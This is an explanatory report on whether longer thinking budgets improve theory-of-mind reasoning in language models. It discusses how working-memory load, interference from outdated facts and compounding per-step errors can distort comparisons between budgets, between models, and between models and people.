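# Does more thinking time improve social reasoning in AI models, and how does working-memory load distort the comparison?

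## What is being compared, and what could confound it?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, and each run of its network (a forward pass) produces one token. Since late 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers promoted the early ones mainly for their advances in mathematics, science and programming. Researchers have since asked whether the extra steps also help with social reasoning, which means inferring what other people know, want and mean, and acting on it. This is hard to test because most social tests also require the subject to remember who was where and who heard what. A better score may therefore come from understanding other people better or simply from keeping better track of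 these details.

### Reasoning models and how to vary their thinking

An ordinary language model begins its answer with the first token it writes. A user can get it to write intermediate steps with an instruction such as "let's think step by step", but only a reasoning model has been trained to do so at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first version, R1-Zero, its engineers took a model that had only learned to continue text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They instructed it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program then checked the final answers, for instance by running code against test cases, and awarded points for a correct answer and for the right format.

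The training algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for its group of 16 and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness earns a point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the network to make text with positive values more likely and text with negative values less likely. Nobody grades the content of the intermediate steps, so training favors whatever steps tend to lead to correct answers.

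DeepSeek added further training stages for the released model, including training on general helpfulness. But the long reasoning developed through training on problems whose answers a program can check, and questions like "what did my sister mean by that?" rarely have such answers. The training procedure could improve social reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Inference-time computation is the computation a model does while answering, as opposed to during training. A thinking budget is the amount of intermediate text a model may write. Experimenters can set this budget in several ways, and the method affects how their results should be interpreted.

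The crudest way to vary thinking time is an on/off switch. In the models described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a single network has both a thinking and a non-thinking mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that switching thinking off places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and that the model has learned in training to answer directly after such a block.

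Effort levels offer finer control, but each level is less precisely defined. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. A level influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix the amount, so a model writes fewer tokens for an easy task than for a hard one at the same level. *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, likewise describes effort as "soft guidance", and at the low setting Claude skips thinking altogether on simple tasks. Two questions at "medium" may therefore get very different amounts of thought, and a study that reports only the level omits the amount of thinking, which is what it meant to vary.

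A token limit at least fixes the maximum length of the thinking. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of decisions about images, video and other material, had each model write one thought of up to 2,048 tokens per question. It then cut that thought after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, added the marker that normally ends the thinking, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. Because all six measurements use the same thought, luck in how the thought began cannot explain a difference between them. The method is somewhat artificial, since a thought cut at 128 tokens may stop in mid-sentence, and a model told to be brief might have used those tokens better.

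An experimenter can also make a model think for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes "budget forcing", which either ends the thinking early or extends it by blocking the end marker and appending the word "Wait". OpenAI warns that its cap on output covers both thinking and the answer, so a model can reach the cap before it writes any visible answer. Marking that empty reply as wrong would treat running out of tokens as a lack of ability.

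In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times independently, and a rule such as majority vote picks the final answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish this from lengthening a single line of thought and from searching over unfinished lines of thought and pursuing the promising ones. They object to combining all of these into one number called "budget". The objection has some force for social tests, because step 40 of a long thought can use what step 10 established about who left the room, whereas forty separate attempts can't build on one another. Repeated sampling therefore does not count as a thinking budget in this report.

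### Comparing budgets and comparing models

Many studies measure the effect of thinking by comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one. A common pair is GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, and o1-preview, the company's first released reasoning model. If o1-preview scores higher on a test of social reasoning, the score cannot be attributed to thinking time, because the models differ in other ways. o1-preview wrote more before answering, but it had also been through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in DeepSeek's case) aimed at reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that both this extra training and longer thinking improve results. The two models may also differ in size and training data. Hariri and colleagues make the same complaint about comparisons among openly available reasoning models, which can differ at once in training signal, style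 of reasoning, budget and how the final answer is chosen.

Changing the thinking budget of a single model avoids this, because the model's size, knowledge and weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. When Anthropic introduced a thinking switch for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it stressed in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that the switch gives more time to "the very same model" and does not call up another one.

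Comparing the same model with thinking on and off still leaves some confounds. The Qwen team fine-tuned its largest models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, so turning thinking off removes the written reasoning but also switches the model to a second trained style. "No thinking" can also refer to different settings. In *S1Arena-MM*, some models received a slightly different prompt with thinking switched off than with thinking on and a budget of zero. These confounds are minor compared with the differences between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they matter when interpreting small effects.

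A bigger problem is that researchers cannot turn thinking off in some models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that Claude was the only model in their analysis that let them turn it off entirely. They point out that it is hard to link performance to thinking in a model that always thinks. The option to turn thinking off has since become rarer among leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none", and according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking* documentation, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 do not let users turn thinking off or set a token budget for it. Outside researchers can still compare low effort with high effort on these models, but they cannot force an answer with no thinking, so the cleanest experiments tend to use older or openly available models.

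### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, believe, want or feel, and to use that to predict or influence them. Its best-known test is the Sally-Anne test, which developmental psychologists built in the 1980s for young children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

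The correct answer is the basket. Because Sally's belief is false, the answer shows whether the child is using her belief or the toy's actual location. If she had watched the move, a child could correctly answer "the box" without considering her mind. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that three-year-olds consistently fail this and similar tasks across hundreds of replications. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two control questions that experimenters usually add, which ask where the toy is now and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets these wrong hasn't followed the story, so their answer about Sally means little.

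Psychologists grade such questions by order of belief, the number of minds nested in them. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second order. The two answers differ if Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally then thinks it is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket. Counting conventions vary, and *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) puts the observer in the ordinary Sally-Anne test at depth zero. With five characters and one marble, there are five first-order beliefs to track and twenty second-order ones, so raising the order of a question often increases the memory load too.

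Researchers disagree about what passing a theory-of-mind test proves. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish giving the same answers as people from using the same computation to reach them. A subject might say Anne's missing fork is in the kitchen because Anne left it there, or because forks are usually in kitchens. Test scores measure the answers directly but provide only indirect evidence about the computation.

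The subject of the Sally-Anne test is also a spectator, who answers questions about characters in a story or dialogue and does nothing that affects them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that people mostly use theory of mind as participants. The participant's skill, which they call planning theory of mind, is the ability to choose actions that lead another agent to particular beliefs or decisions. They test it with a persuasion game. In the marble story, the corresponding task would be to play Anne and say something that keeps Sally away from the box.

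Wagner and colleagues add that the question in a spectator test reveals that someone's belief matters and usually how many levels of nested belief to consider, whereas a participant has to notice this unprompted. Tasks in which the subject acts are therefore closer to ordinary social life. But they are also longer and require planning and keeping track of what each side has said, so subjects can fail them for reasons that have little to do with understanding people.

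### Memory as a confound

In people, working memory is the limited store that holds and updates information during a task. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, and *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts the current estimate of its capacity at about four chunks, plus or minus one. A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit, so the letters F, B and I are a single chunk to most Americans. For language models, the term loosely means whatever does the same job. The steps a model writes out may do so, and Moore and colleagues credit o1-preview's extra tokens with giving it "a much-expanded working memory". Memory load is the number of items a task requires the subject to hold and update at once.

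At an imaginary dinner for eight, while her brother Paul is in the kitchen, Nina announces that she has lost her job. Half an hour and several conversations later, Paul jokes that Nina's firm could never manage without her, and she leaves the table. One guest concludes that Paul is cruel, having forgotten that he was out of the room for Nina's announcement. If reminded, the guest would immediately see that the joke was innocent. The guest can reason well about what other people don't know but lost track of who heard what, so a notepad would have prevented the mistake without making the guest any better at understanding people.

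Remembering was an auxiliary demand in that situation, meaning something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Long instructions and unfamiliar answer formats are other examples. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take the idea from developmental psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether young children fail a test because they lack the ability or because of the test's other demands. They note that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is not necessarily easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while putting the same sums in a story changes the auxiliary demands.

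A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result instead. An auxiliary demand becomes a confound when it affects one side of a comparison more than the other. If a long story lowered every subject's score by ten points, all the scores would be too low, but the gaps between them would still be right. Experimenters can check for an unequal effect with a matched control. In *False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age*, participants heard a Sally-Anne story about a toy dog in a sandbox, spent 20 seconds on an unrelated visual search, and then answered a question by pointing to a spot in the sand. On some trials the question was where Sally would look for the dog, and on others it was where she had put it before going inside. The correct spot and the delay are the same for both questions, so a subject who does worse on the belief question has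 a difficulty beyond remembering the spot.

A test of social reasoning can reasonably include memory demands, because keeping track of who heard what is part of getting along with people. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer whose product could harm users may want it to cope with settings of any complexity, and the total score is the right measure for that purpose. But to learn whether thinking improves inference about other minds, researchers have to separate that inference from memory.

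### Three comparisons

The main comparison is between more and less thinking in the same model. One possible confound is that the intermediate text serves as notes. A model that lists who was in the room at each point may score higher on a long story without getting any better at drawing the social inference once it has the facts. Longer thinking can also hurt performance by adding to the load. It takes up space in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, and if it wanders, it gives the model more material to keep straight. If a test is so short and easy that the model passes it without thinking, the test can't reveal a real benefit from thinking.

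Comparing larger models with smaller ones has the drawbacks already described for comparisons between models. Even within one family, models may differ in more than size. The smaller Qwen3 models, for example, learned their thinking and non-thinking modes from the flagship models. Memory load probably also biases the comparison in favor of the larger model. Hu and Frank predicted that auxiliary demands would hurt less capable models more, as they do younger children. If so, a long social test exaggerates the larger model's advantage and may make a small model appear to lack an ability it has. If the memory load is so heavy that both models fail, the test instead hides the difference between them.

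The comparison between models and people is the hardest of the three to make fair, because they do not have the same memory. A model normally has the full text of the story in its input while it answers. A person who has read the story once has about four chunks in working memory and whatever else they remember, unless the experimenter leaves the text on the screen. A long list of names, rooms and movements can then lower people's scores for reasons unrelated to how well they understand other minds, and hide an advantage they would have had on a shorter test. The bias may instead favor people when they can compress the story, since "the brother doesn't know yet" is a single chunk to anyone familiar with family quarrels. Hu and colleagues recommend testing people on the same items wherever possible, instead of assuming that they would get everything right.

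## How does written reasoning serve a model as memory?

A model with the whole story in its input can go back to any sentence, but the story doesn't list who believes what at each point, so the model has to work that out. How much it can work out before writing anything depends on how its network computes, and the limits differ from those of human memory.

### One pass and many passes

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. For every input token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention moves information between tokens. Roughly as Gong (2026) describes it in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, the network scores every earlier token for the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the current token a weighted average of what the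 earlier tokens contain.

A layer can use only the output of the layers below it. If step B needs the result of step A, the network must compute B in a higher layer than A, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that more input makes the computation wider but no deeper.

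Writing a token gets around this. The token enters the next pass at the lowest layer, which can then use a result the model reached in its top layer. A model that writes 500 tokens before answering runs 500 passes in sequence, and each can build on the tokens from earlier passes.

### What intermediate steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of intermediate steps grows with the length of the input. Much of their analysis concerns finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and each new input. A turnstile is an example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

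A transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of any length. Writing a logarithmic number of steps (about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) adds little. With a linear number (about 1,000 for the same input), it can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number (such as the square or cube of the input length), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof of the last two results shows that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with each token it writes.

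The negative results rest on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The positive ones assume an idealized form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for networks that compute with fixed numerical precision, so the benefit of intermediate steps doesn't depend on one set of assumptions. But all these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish whether a particular model needs notes for a story of six sentences.

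He and colleagues measured the limit in small networks. Their task was mathematically equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Without notes, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept the running result correct for about 8, 30 and 110 rotations. Networks that learned to write down the result after every rotation solved sequences of every length up to 128, the longest tested. Replacing those notes with meaningless filler cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% that guessing gives. The filler gave the networks just as many extra tokens, so the benefit came from what the notes contained. Networks that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also stayed at chance.

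The researchers also gave the task in words to the Qwen3 models. With full thinking, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right for 4 rotations and 29% for 8. Without thinking, no model exceeded 3% for any number of rotations tested. A two-layer network trained only on this task could follow 8 rotations without writing out any steps, so Qwen3's failure at 4 can't be due to a shortage of layers alone. Without written reasoning, a general-purpose model may manage far less than its size would allow.

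### A table of beliefs

The following story extends the Sally-Anne test to six events. The table shows where the marble is after each event, what each character believes, and one second-order belief.

| Event | Marble | Sally thinks | Anne thinks | Anne thinks Sally thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sally puts the marble in the basket while Anne watches | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| 2. Sally leaves the room | basket | basket | basket | basket |
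| 3. Anne moves the marble to the box | box | basket | box | basket |
| 4. Sally peeks through the window, unnoticed, and sees the marble in the box | box | box | box | basket |
| 5. Anne goes out to the garden | box | box | box | basket |
| 6. Sally comes back and moves the marble to the drawer | drawer | drawer | box | basket |

By the end, the four columns contain three different places. Events 2 and 5 change nothing in the table, but they determine who will see the next move, so a reader also has to track who is in the room.

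Suppose the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look. Without thinking, the model has to work out the answer internally before it produces its first word, "basket". It could update the whole table, event by event, in successive layers. It could also take a shortcut by finding the latest event that showed Sally where the marble was and that Anne knows Sally saw, which is event 1, and reading off the place. The shortcut takes a few dependent look-ups: who was present at each event, which events count, and which of those came last. Because the story states each new place outright, the number of dependent look-ups hardly grows as the story gets longer.

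So in theory, a model can get such a story right without thinking if it has learned the shortcut, but it may not have. In one task that He and colleagues describe, a network of fixed depth can in principle get every answer right, yet on long inputs their trained networks got only a quarter right without notes.

Other stories have no such shortcut. If Sally swaps the contents of the box and the drawer, the marble's new place depends on where it was before, and the result of a second swap depends on the result of the first. He and colleagues classify tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements as a serial task, so any network of fixed depth gets some share of long inputs wrong. Gossip can create similar chains. If Anne tells Ben where she thinks the marble is and Ben tells Carla, Carla's belief depends on Ben's, which depends on Anne's.

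With thinking, the model can write out the table. To produce the row for event 4, it needs only the row for event 3 and the sentence about the window. At the end it answers the question by copying one entry. But to write the row, the model still has to infer that Sally's belief changes and that Anne's view of Sally's belief doesn't, because Anne hasn't noticed Sally at the window. Writing down the result saves the model from redoing that inference later, but if the inference is wrong, the mistake stays in the notes.

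### Storing the text and finding the right item

Models store text far better than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 models with and without thinking. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated all sequences of up to 20 digits. In another task, subjects read sentences such as "Alice lives in New York" and "Alice moved to Boston", and had to say where someone lived after every two sentences. The models scored nearly perfectly on all ten tasks, with or without thinking. Short lists of facts with occasional updates, which quickly overload people, are therefore too easy to show whether thinking helps such models.

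Models differ when a task requires more than repetition. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 83% when they had to give 15 digits in reverse. People usually manage about 5 digits backward, so the better models were still well ahead. In two other tasks, the models had to remember items while checking equations or judging sentences. They scored between 66% and 99%, compared with rough human averages of 53% and 48% from earlier studies.

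The models lost this lead in the n-back task, which requires constant updating. The subject sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, R, K, the third letter is a match. On 2-back, all six models scored below the human average of 91%. On 3-back, they scored between 67% and 85%, while people score about 75%.

Researchers first gave the n-back task to a language model in 2023, when *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* reported that performance fell as n rose and interpreted the pattern as a capacity limit like the human one. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised the possibility that the models had misunderstood the task. They had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed what task it was doing. Under 2-back instructions,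 the weakest model they tested, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the correct letter only 9% of the time because it was consistently doing 1-back. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted toward 1-back as its errors accumulated. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the correct letter 99% of the time on 2-back and, after seeing worked examples from 1-back upward, 72% of the time on 10-back. For the weaker models, then, understanding the instructions was a hard auxiliary demand, so their scores were a poor measure of memory.

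Misunderstanding doesn't explain all the errors, however. Gong tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters, gave each three solved examples, and had them answer immediately. Performance still fell steadily from 1-back to 6-back. Like people, the models mistook lures (letters that had appeared one step too early or too late) for matches. On 2-back, they wrongly answered "match" for 79% of lures but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

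One advantage of testing a model is that researchers can look inside it. When the models missed a true match on 2-back, the parts of the network that carried out the task had still attended to the right letter in 84% of cases. A simple classifier reading the network's internal numbers could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the models' own answers barely distinguished them. Gong then tried sharpening the models' attention, which hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the competing letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons. In these models, the network found the correct letter, but traces of the other letters interfered with the answer. These older models answered without thinking, so the result describes unwritten computation, whose load written steps could reduce.

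### Outdated values

Many facts in social stories stop being true as the story goes on. This outdated information can disrupt memory for what replaced it, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured it by giving models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer", and asking for the last value in each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. Most errors were earlier values from the same category, although at the heaviest loads the models increasingly named words that had never appeared.

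Longer input could have caused the decline, so the researchers also kept the text length fixed and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with all 46. Across models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. The model made almost no errors on long texts without updates, but with repeated updates it made 333, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable. As in Gong's experiments, the correct information was still present in the model. On a related set of dialogues, when the model answered with an old value, a classifier applied to its final layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85%.

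They explain this with a simplified one-layer network, in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. The odds of choosing the current value over any of the *k* old ones are

e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)),

where s_c is the attention score of the current value, s_1 to s_k are the scores of the old ones, and T controls how strongly differences in score count. Suppose the current value receives three times as much attention as each old one. Against a single old value it wins 75% of the time. Against nine it wins only 25% of the time, although its own score hasn't changed.

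Interference can raise a model's score on a false-belief test as well as lower it. After event 3 in the marble story, "basket" is an outdated answer to where the marble is but the correct answer to where Sally thinks it is. A model that fails to update the marble's position will appear to understand Sally's false belief. A model that has learned to favor the latest value will say "box" and appear unable to reason about her. The control question about where the marble is now would reveal the first model's problem but not the second's.

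### Does thinking help with updating?

If written steps work as memory, they should help most on tasks where models have trouble updating information. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from old or small models.

Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with closely related ordinary models. In three of the four pairs, the reasoning model did no better or did worse, and with more than about 100 updates per category the reasoning models ran out of output space. De Langis and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helped weaker models reverse digits but didn't help with remembering words while judging sentences. The reasoning often repeated itself without reaching an answer.

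They also tested two other executive functions, the mental abilities that control what a person attends to and does. In one test, the model has to identify the middle letter in a row while the letters around it point to a different response. Reasoning raised accuracy on these rows from 47% to 91% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 64% to 98.5% for a larger Qwen model. The other test is a card-sorting game of 102 turns, in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got between 22% and 53% depending on the instructions, compared with 30% to 39% for the older Qwen2-7B. The reasoning version of Llama did no better than the ordinary one. Thinking helped with a single decision but not reliably with a rule that the model had to keep revising. The models in each pair also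 differ in training, so this contrast is only suggestive.

Guo and colleagues found that allowing Qwen a longer direct answer did not change its accuracy, but asking it to reason briefly raised it. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave outdated answers to 32 of 36 questions even when it reasoned briefly, while the newer GPT-5 and Gemini models answered all 36 correctly.

Recent reasoning models still often fail when the updates are harder. The same researchers wrote logs in which 2,048 operations moved parcels among 16 slots, each depending on the result of earlier moves, and asked which parcel was now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's 22 failures occurred because it reached its output limit. When the researchers gave the models a list of the final contents instead of the log, both answered all 40 correctly. The models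 could read the final contents from a list but often couldn't work them out from the log, even with thinking. Social tests usually involve far fewer events, so this result doesn't show that such models would lose track of a short story. A later section covers experiments that vary the number of belief changes in social stories.

### How far the comparison with human memory goes

The strongest parallel with human working memory is in the errors. People and models both confuse an item with a similar one from a nearby position, and both do worse when they have more to update. Gong concludes that the errors fit theories that attribute the limits of human working memory to interference between items.

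But a model's input doesn't fade as a person's memory does, and interference affects models and people differently. Wang and Sun cite earlier research in which people's recall levels off as old values pile up and improves when they are told to forget those values. The models' recall kept falling, and instructions to forget hardly helped. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that old values disrupted memory for new ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, which is the opposite of the usual human pattern. A model may therefore easily recall lists of digits or names that exhaust a person's working memory, yet have trouble recalling a fact after a long series of updates that would barely affect a person's recall.

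Written thinking resembles a notepad more than it resembles working memory. It doesn't fade, the model can reread it at any time, and it can hold far more than four chunks. A reasoning model therefore has an aid that a person tested without pencil and paper lacks. But a written record can also mislead the model. When Hu and Lewis filled Gemma's record with answers that followed the 1-back rule, Gemma increasingly continued with that rule despite its instructions.

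A model with a longer thinking budget has the same advantage over itself with a shorter one. At event 4 in the marble story, the longer budget helps the model both work out that Anne doesn't know about the window and keep that conclusion until someone asks about it. Experimenters could separate these two benefits by giving the model a list of who saw each event, much as Guo and colleagues supplied the final contents of the slots. The model would then no longer need thinking to keep track of who saw what, so any remaining benefit from thinking would have to come from what it infers.

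## How can memory load and task length hide or create a difference in ability?

Giving a model a list of who saw what would remove much of the memory load from a social test. Psychologists who study adults have more often added load, by giving people something else to remember and measuring whether they get worse at using another person's perspective.

### People under load

In *Reflexively mindblind*, Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) used the director task, in which a participant and a director face each other across a set of shelves and the director asks the participant for objects. Some slots have a back, so only the participant can see into them. If the director asks for the large ball and the largest ball is in one of those slots, the director must mean the largest ball the director can see.

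In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, participants with less working-memory capacity took less account of what the speaker knew. In the second, a demanding side task had the same effect. The researchers concluded that people automatically interpret instructions from their own point of view and consider the speaker's only when they have attention to spare.

But a second task makes people worse at many things, so the drop may have had nothing to do with reasoning about other minds. Mills, Dumontheil and colleagues (*Multitasking during social interactions in adolescence and early adulthood*, 2015) pointed out that the earlier study lacked a non-social version of the task, and built one. Their 61 participants, all female and aged 11 to 17 or 22 to 30, first saw either one or three two-digit numbers to remember. They then heard a male or female voice ask for an object on a set of shelves.

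In the social version, a man and a woman stood on opposite sides of the shelves, and participants had to consider what the speaker could see. In the control version, a red cross showed whether objects in the gray slots were off limits for the voice giving the instruction. The shelves, instructions and correct objects were the same in both versions, but in the control participants only had to follow a rule.

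Remembering three numbers instead of one lowered accuracy by about 10% in adults and 15% in adolescents. The drop was similar in the director and control versions of the task, so the accuracy scores provide no evidence that memory load affected perspective-taking in particular. Without the control, the same drop would have looked like a failure to consider the director.

Response times did show an effect specific to the social version. Participants took longer when they had to ignore the gray slots. In the fitted model, the heavier load barely changed this delay in the control version (576 to 612 milliseconds) but raised it from 543 to 865 milliseconds in the social version. A little under half of that rise came from faster responses when the director shared the participant's view, so load slowed perspective-taking itself by less than the full 322 milliseconds.

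Psychologists also disagree about how social the director task is. *Error rate on the director's task* explains that people make about as many errors when they instead work out what a photograph taken from the far side of the shelves would show. They may therefore solve the director task by mentally switching sides, without thinking about the director's mind. But participants from collectivist cultures make fewer errors than others, which suggests that the task is partly social.

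In simpler experiments, people judge what a figure in a picture can see. In *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a second task interfered more with judging the figure's view than with judging one's own. *Is Working Memory Necessary for Both Selection and Calculation* replicated this only in part. Under load, adults had more trouble working out what the figure could see, but no more trouble choosing between that view and their own. Children had more trouble with both.

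Reasoning about someone's false belief takes effort even when people don't have to infer it. In *The cost of thinking about false beliefs*, Apperly, Back and colleagues (2008) gave adults a task that told them about someone's false belief, and the adults still had difficulty. The paper attributes this to holding the belief and the conflicting facts in mind and using them to make a judgment, rather than to taking them in. This makes it harder to separate the effect of memory from social reasoning, because reasoning about a false belief always involves some of this memory work.

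### What failing a false-belief test means

Developmental psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) lists what the Sally-Anne test requires even of a child who understands that beliefs can be false. The child has to follow two characters, realize that Sally couldn't have seen the move, and remember both the old and the new location. The child must also understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look, and override the useful rule that people go where the thing they want is.

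They support this argument with tests that have a similar structure but involve no beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box behind a screen. The experimenter then puts a second marble in another box in front of the screen, moves that marble to a basket, and asks where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds fail both tests, so their failure on the Sally-Anne test doesn't show that their difficulty is with beliefs. Older autistic children pass both tests and still fail the Sally-Anne test, which is much better evidence of a specific difficulty with beliefs.

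Bloom and German's second reason is that children can reason about minds well before they pass the false-belief task. In one experiment, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while their parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured to its location more often if the parent had been absent.

*Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes the two main camps in this dispute. Empiricists believe that children acquire the concept of belief at around age four. Nativists believe that younger children already have it but fail because the test demands too much attention and self-control. Simplified tests seem to support the nativists, since three-year-olds often pass when the question is clearer or they have a memory aid.

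The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied to such findings in 1993 that they show at best a "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some three-year-olds. Bloom and German concede that simplifying the test lowers the age of success by only about six months to a year. An empiricist can accept that and conclude that children's understanding changes slightly earlier than the harder test suggests. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) defend a third position, that children develop a full understanding of beliefs in steps. If they are right, an easier test may reveal an earlier step rather than a complete ability that the harder test hid.

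Bloom and German would keep the test for some purposes. They argue that failing it may mean little, but that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding. Passing is weaker evidence of ability in a language model, which may have seen many versions of the Sally-Anne story in training. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that models can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

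### How small errors multiply

Longer tests also demand more memory. Suppose a subject has to update its record of who knows what after each event, and gets the final answer right only if every update is right. If each update has probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *n* right is *p*ⁿ. The table compares two systems whose accuracy on a single step differs by only four percentage points.

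| Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 95% accuracy per step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| 17 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 |
| 200 | 13% | under 0.01% | 13 |

Every row compares the same two systems. On a two-step test, a researcher might call them about equally good. On a seventeen-step test, one scores twice as high as the other. The persuasion game that Moore and colleagues use has seventeen items of information. On a 200-step test, both systems look poor. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too close to the maximum to show a difference, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom.

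None of these steps has to be social. If longer thinking merely raised a model's accuracy at tracking events from 95% to 99% per step, its score on a seventeen-step social test would double.

A test can also hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a correct answer requires both an accurate record of who knows what and a correct inference from it. System A draws the right inference 90% of the time but has an accurate record only 30% of the time. System B draws the right inference 60% of the time and has an accurate record 45% of the time. If the two are independent, both systems score 27% (0.9 × 0.3 for A and 0.6 × 0.45 for B). If an experimenter gave both systems an accurate record, A would score 90% and B 60%.

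Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a confusing story may cause mistakes in both the record and the inference. The failures then tend to fall on the same questions, and the overall score is higher than the product. Without assuming independence, A could score anywhere from 20% to 30%, and B anywhere from 5% to 45%. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict a combined score from separate averages for memory and social inference, so they have to test both on the same items.

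Guessing also shrinks differences. If a question has two possible answers and a subject who has lost track guesses, the seventeen-step scores become 92% and 71%, which halves the gap.

A system that checks its work can do much better than the table suggests. If it corrects four out of five mistakes, its error rate falls from 5% per step to 1%, and the weaker system performs like the stronger one. With more thinking time, a model can reread the story and make these corrections.

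Some stories also make earlier mistakes irrelevant. If Sally comes back and looks in the box, it no longer matters whether the reader was wrong about where she thought the marble was. But when characters swap the contents of closed containers, an early mistake carries through to the end.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, as when the Gemma model in Hu and Lewis's experiment drifted toward the wrong n-back rule after its own errors. These further mistakes lower the score on tests that give credit for each step, but not on tests where a single error already makes the final answer wrong. They can also cancel the benefit of a story that would otherwise have corrected the reader.

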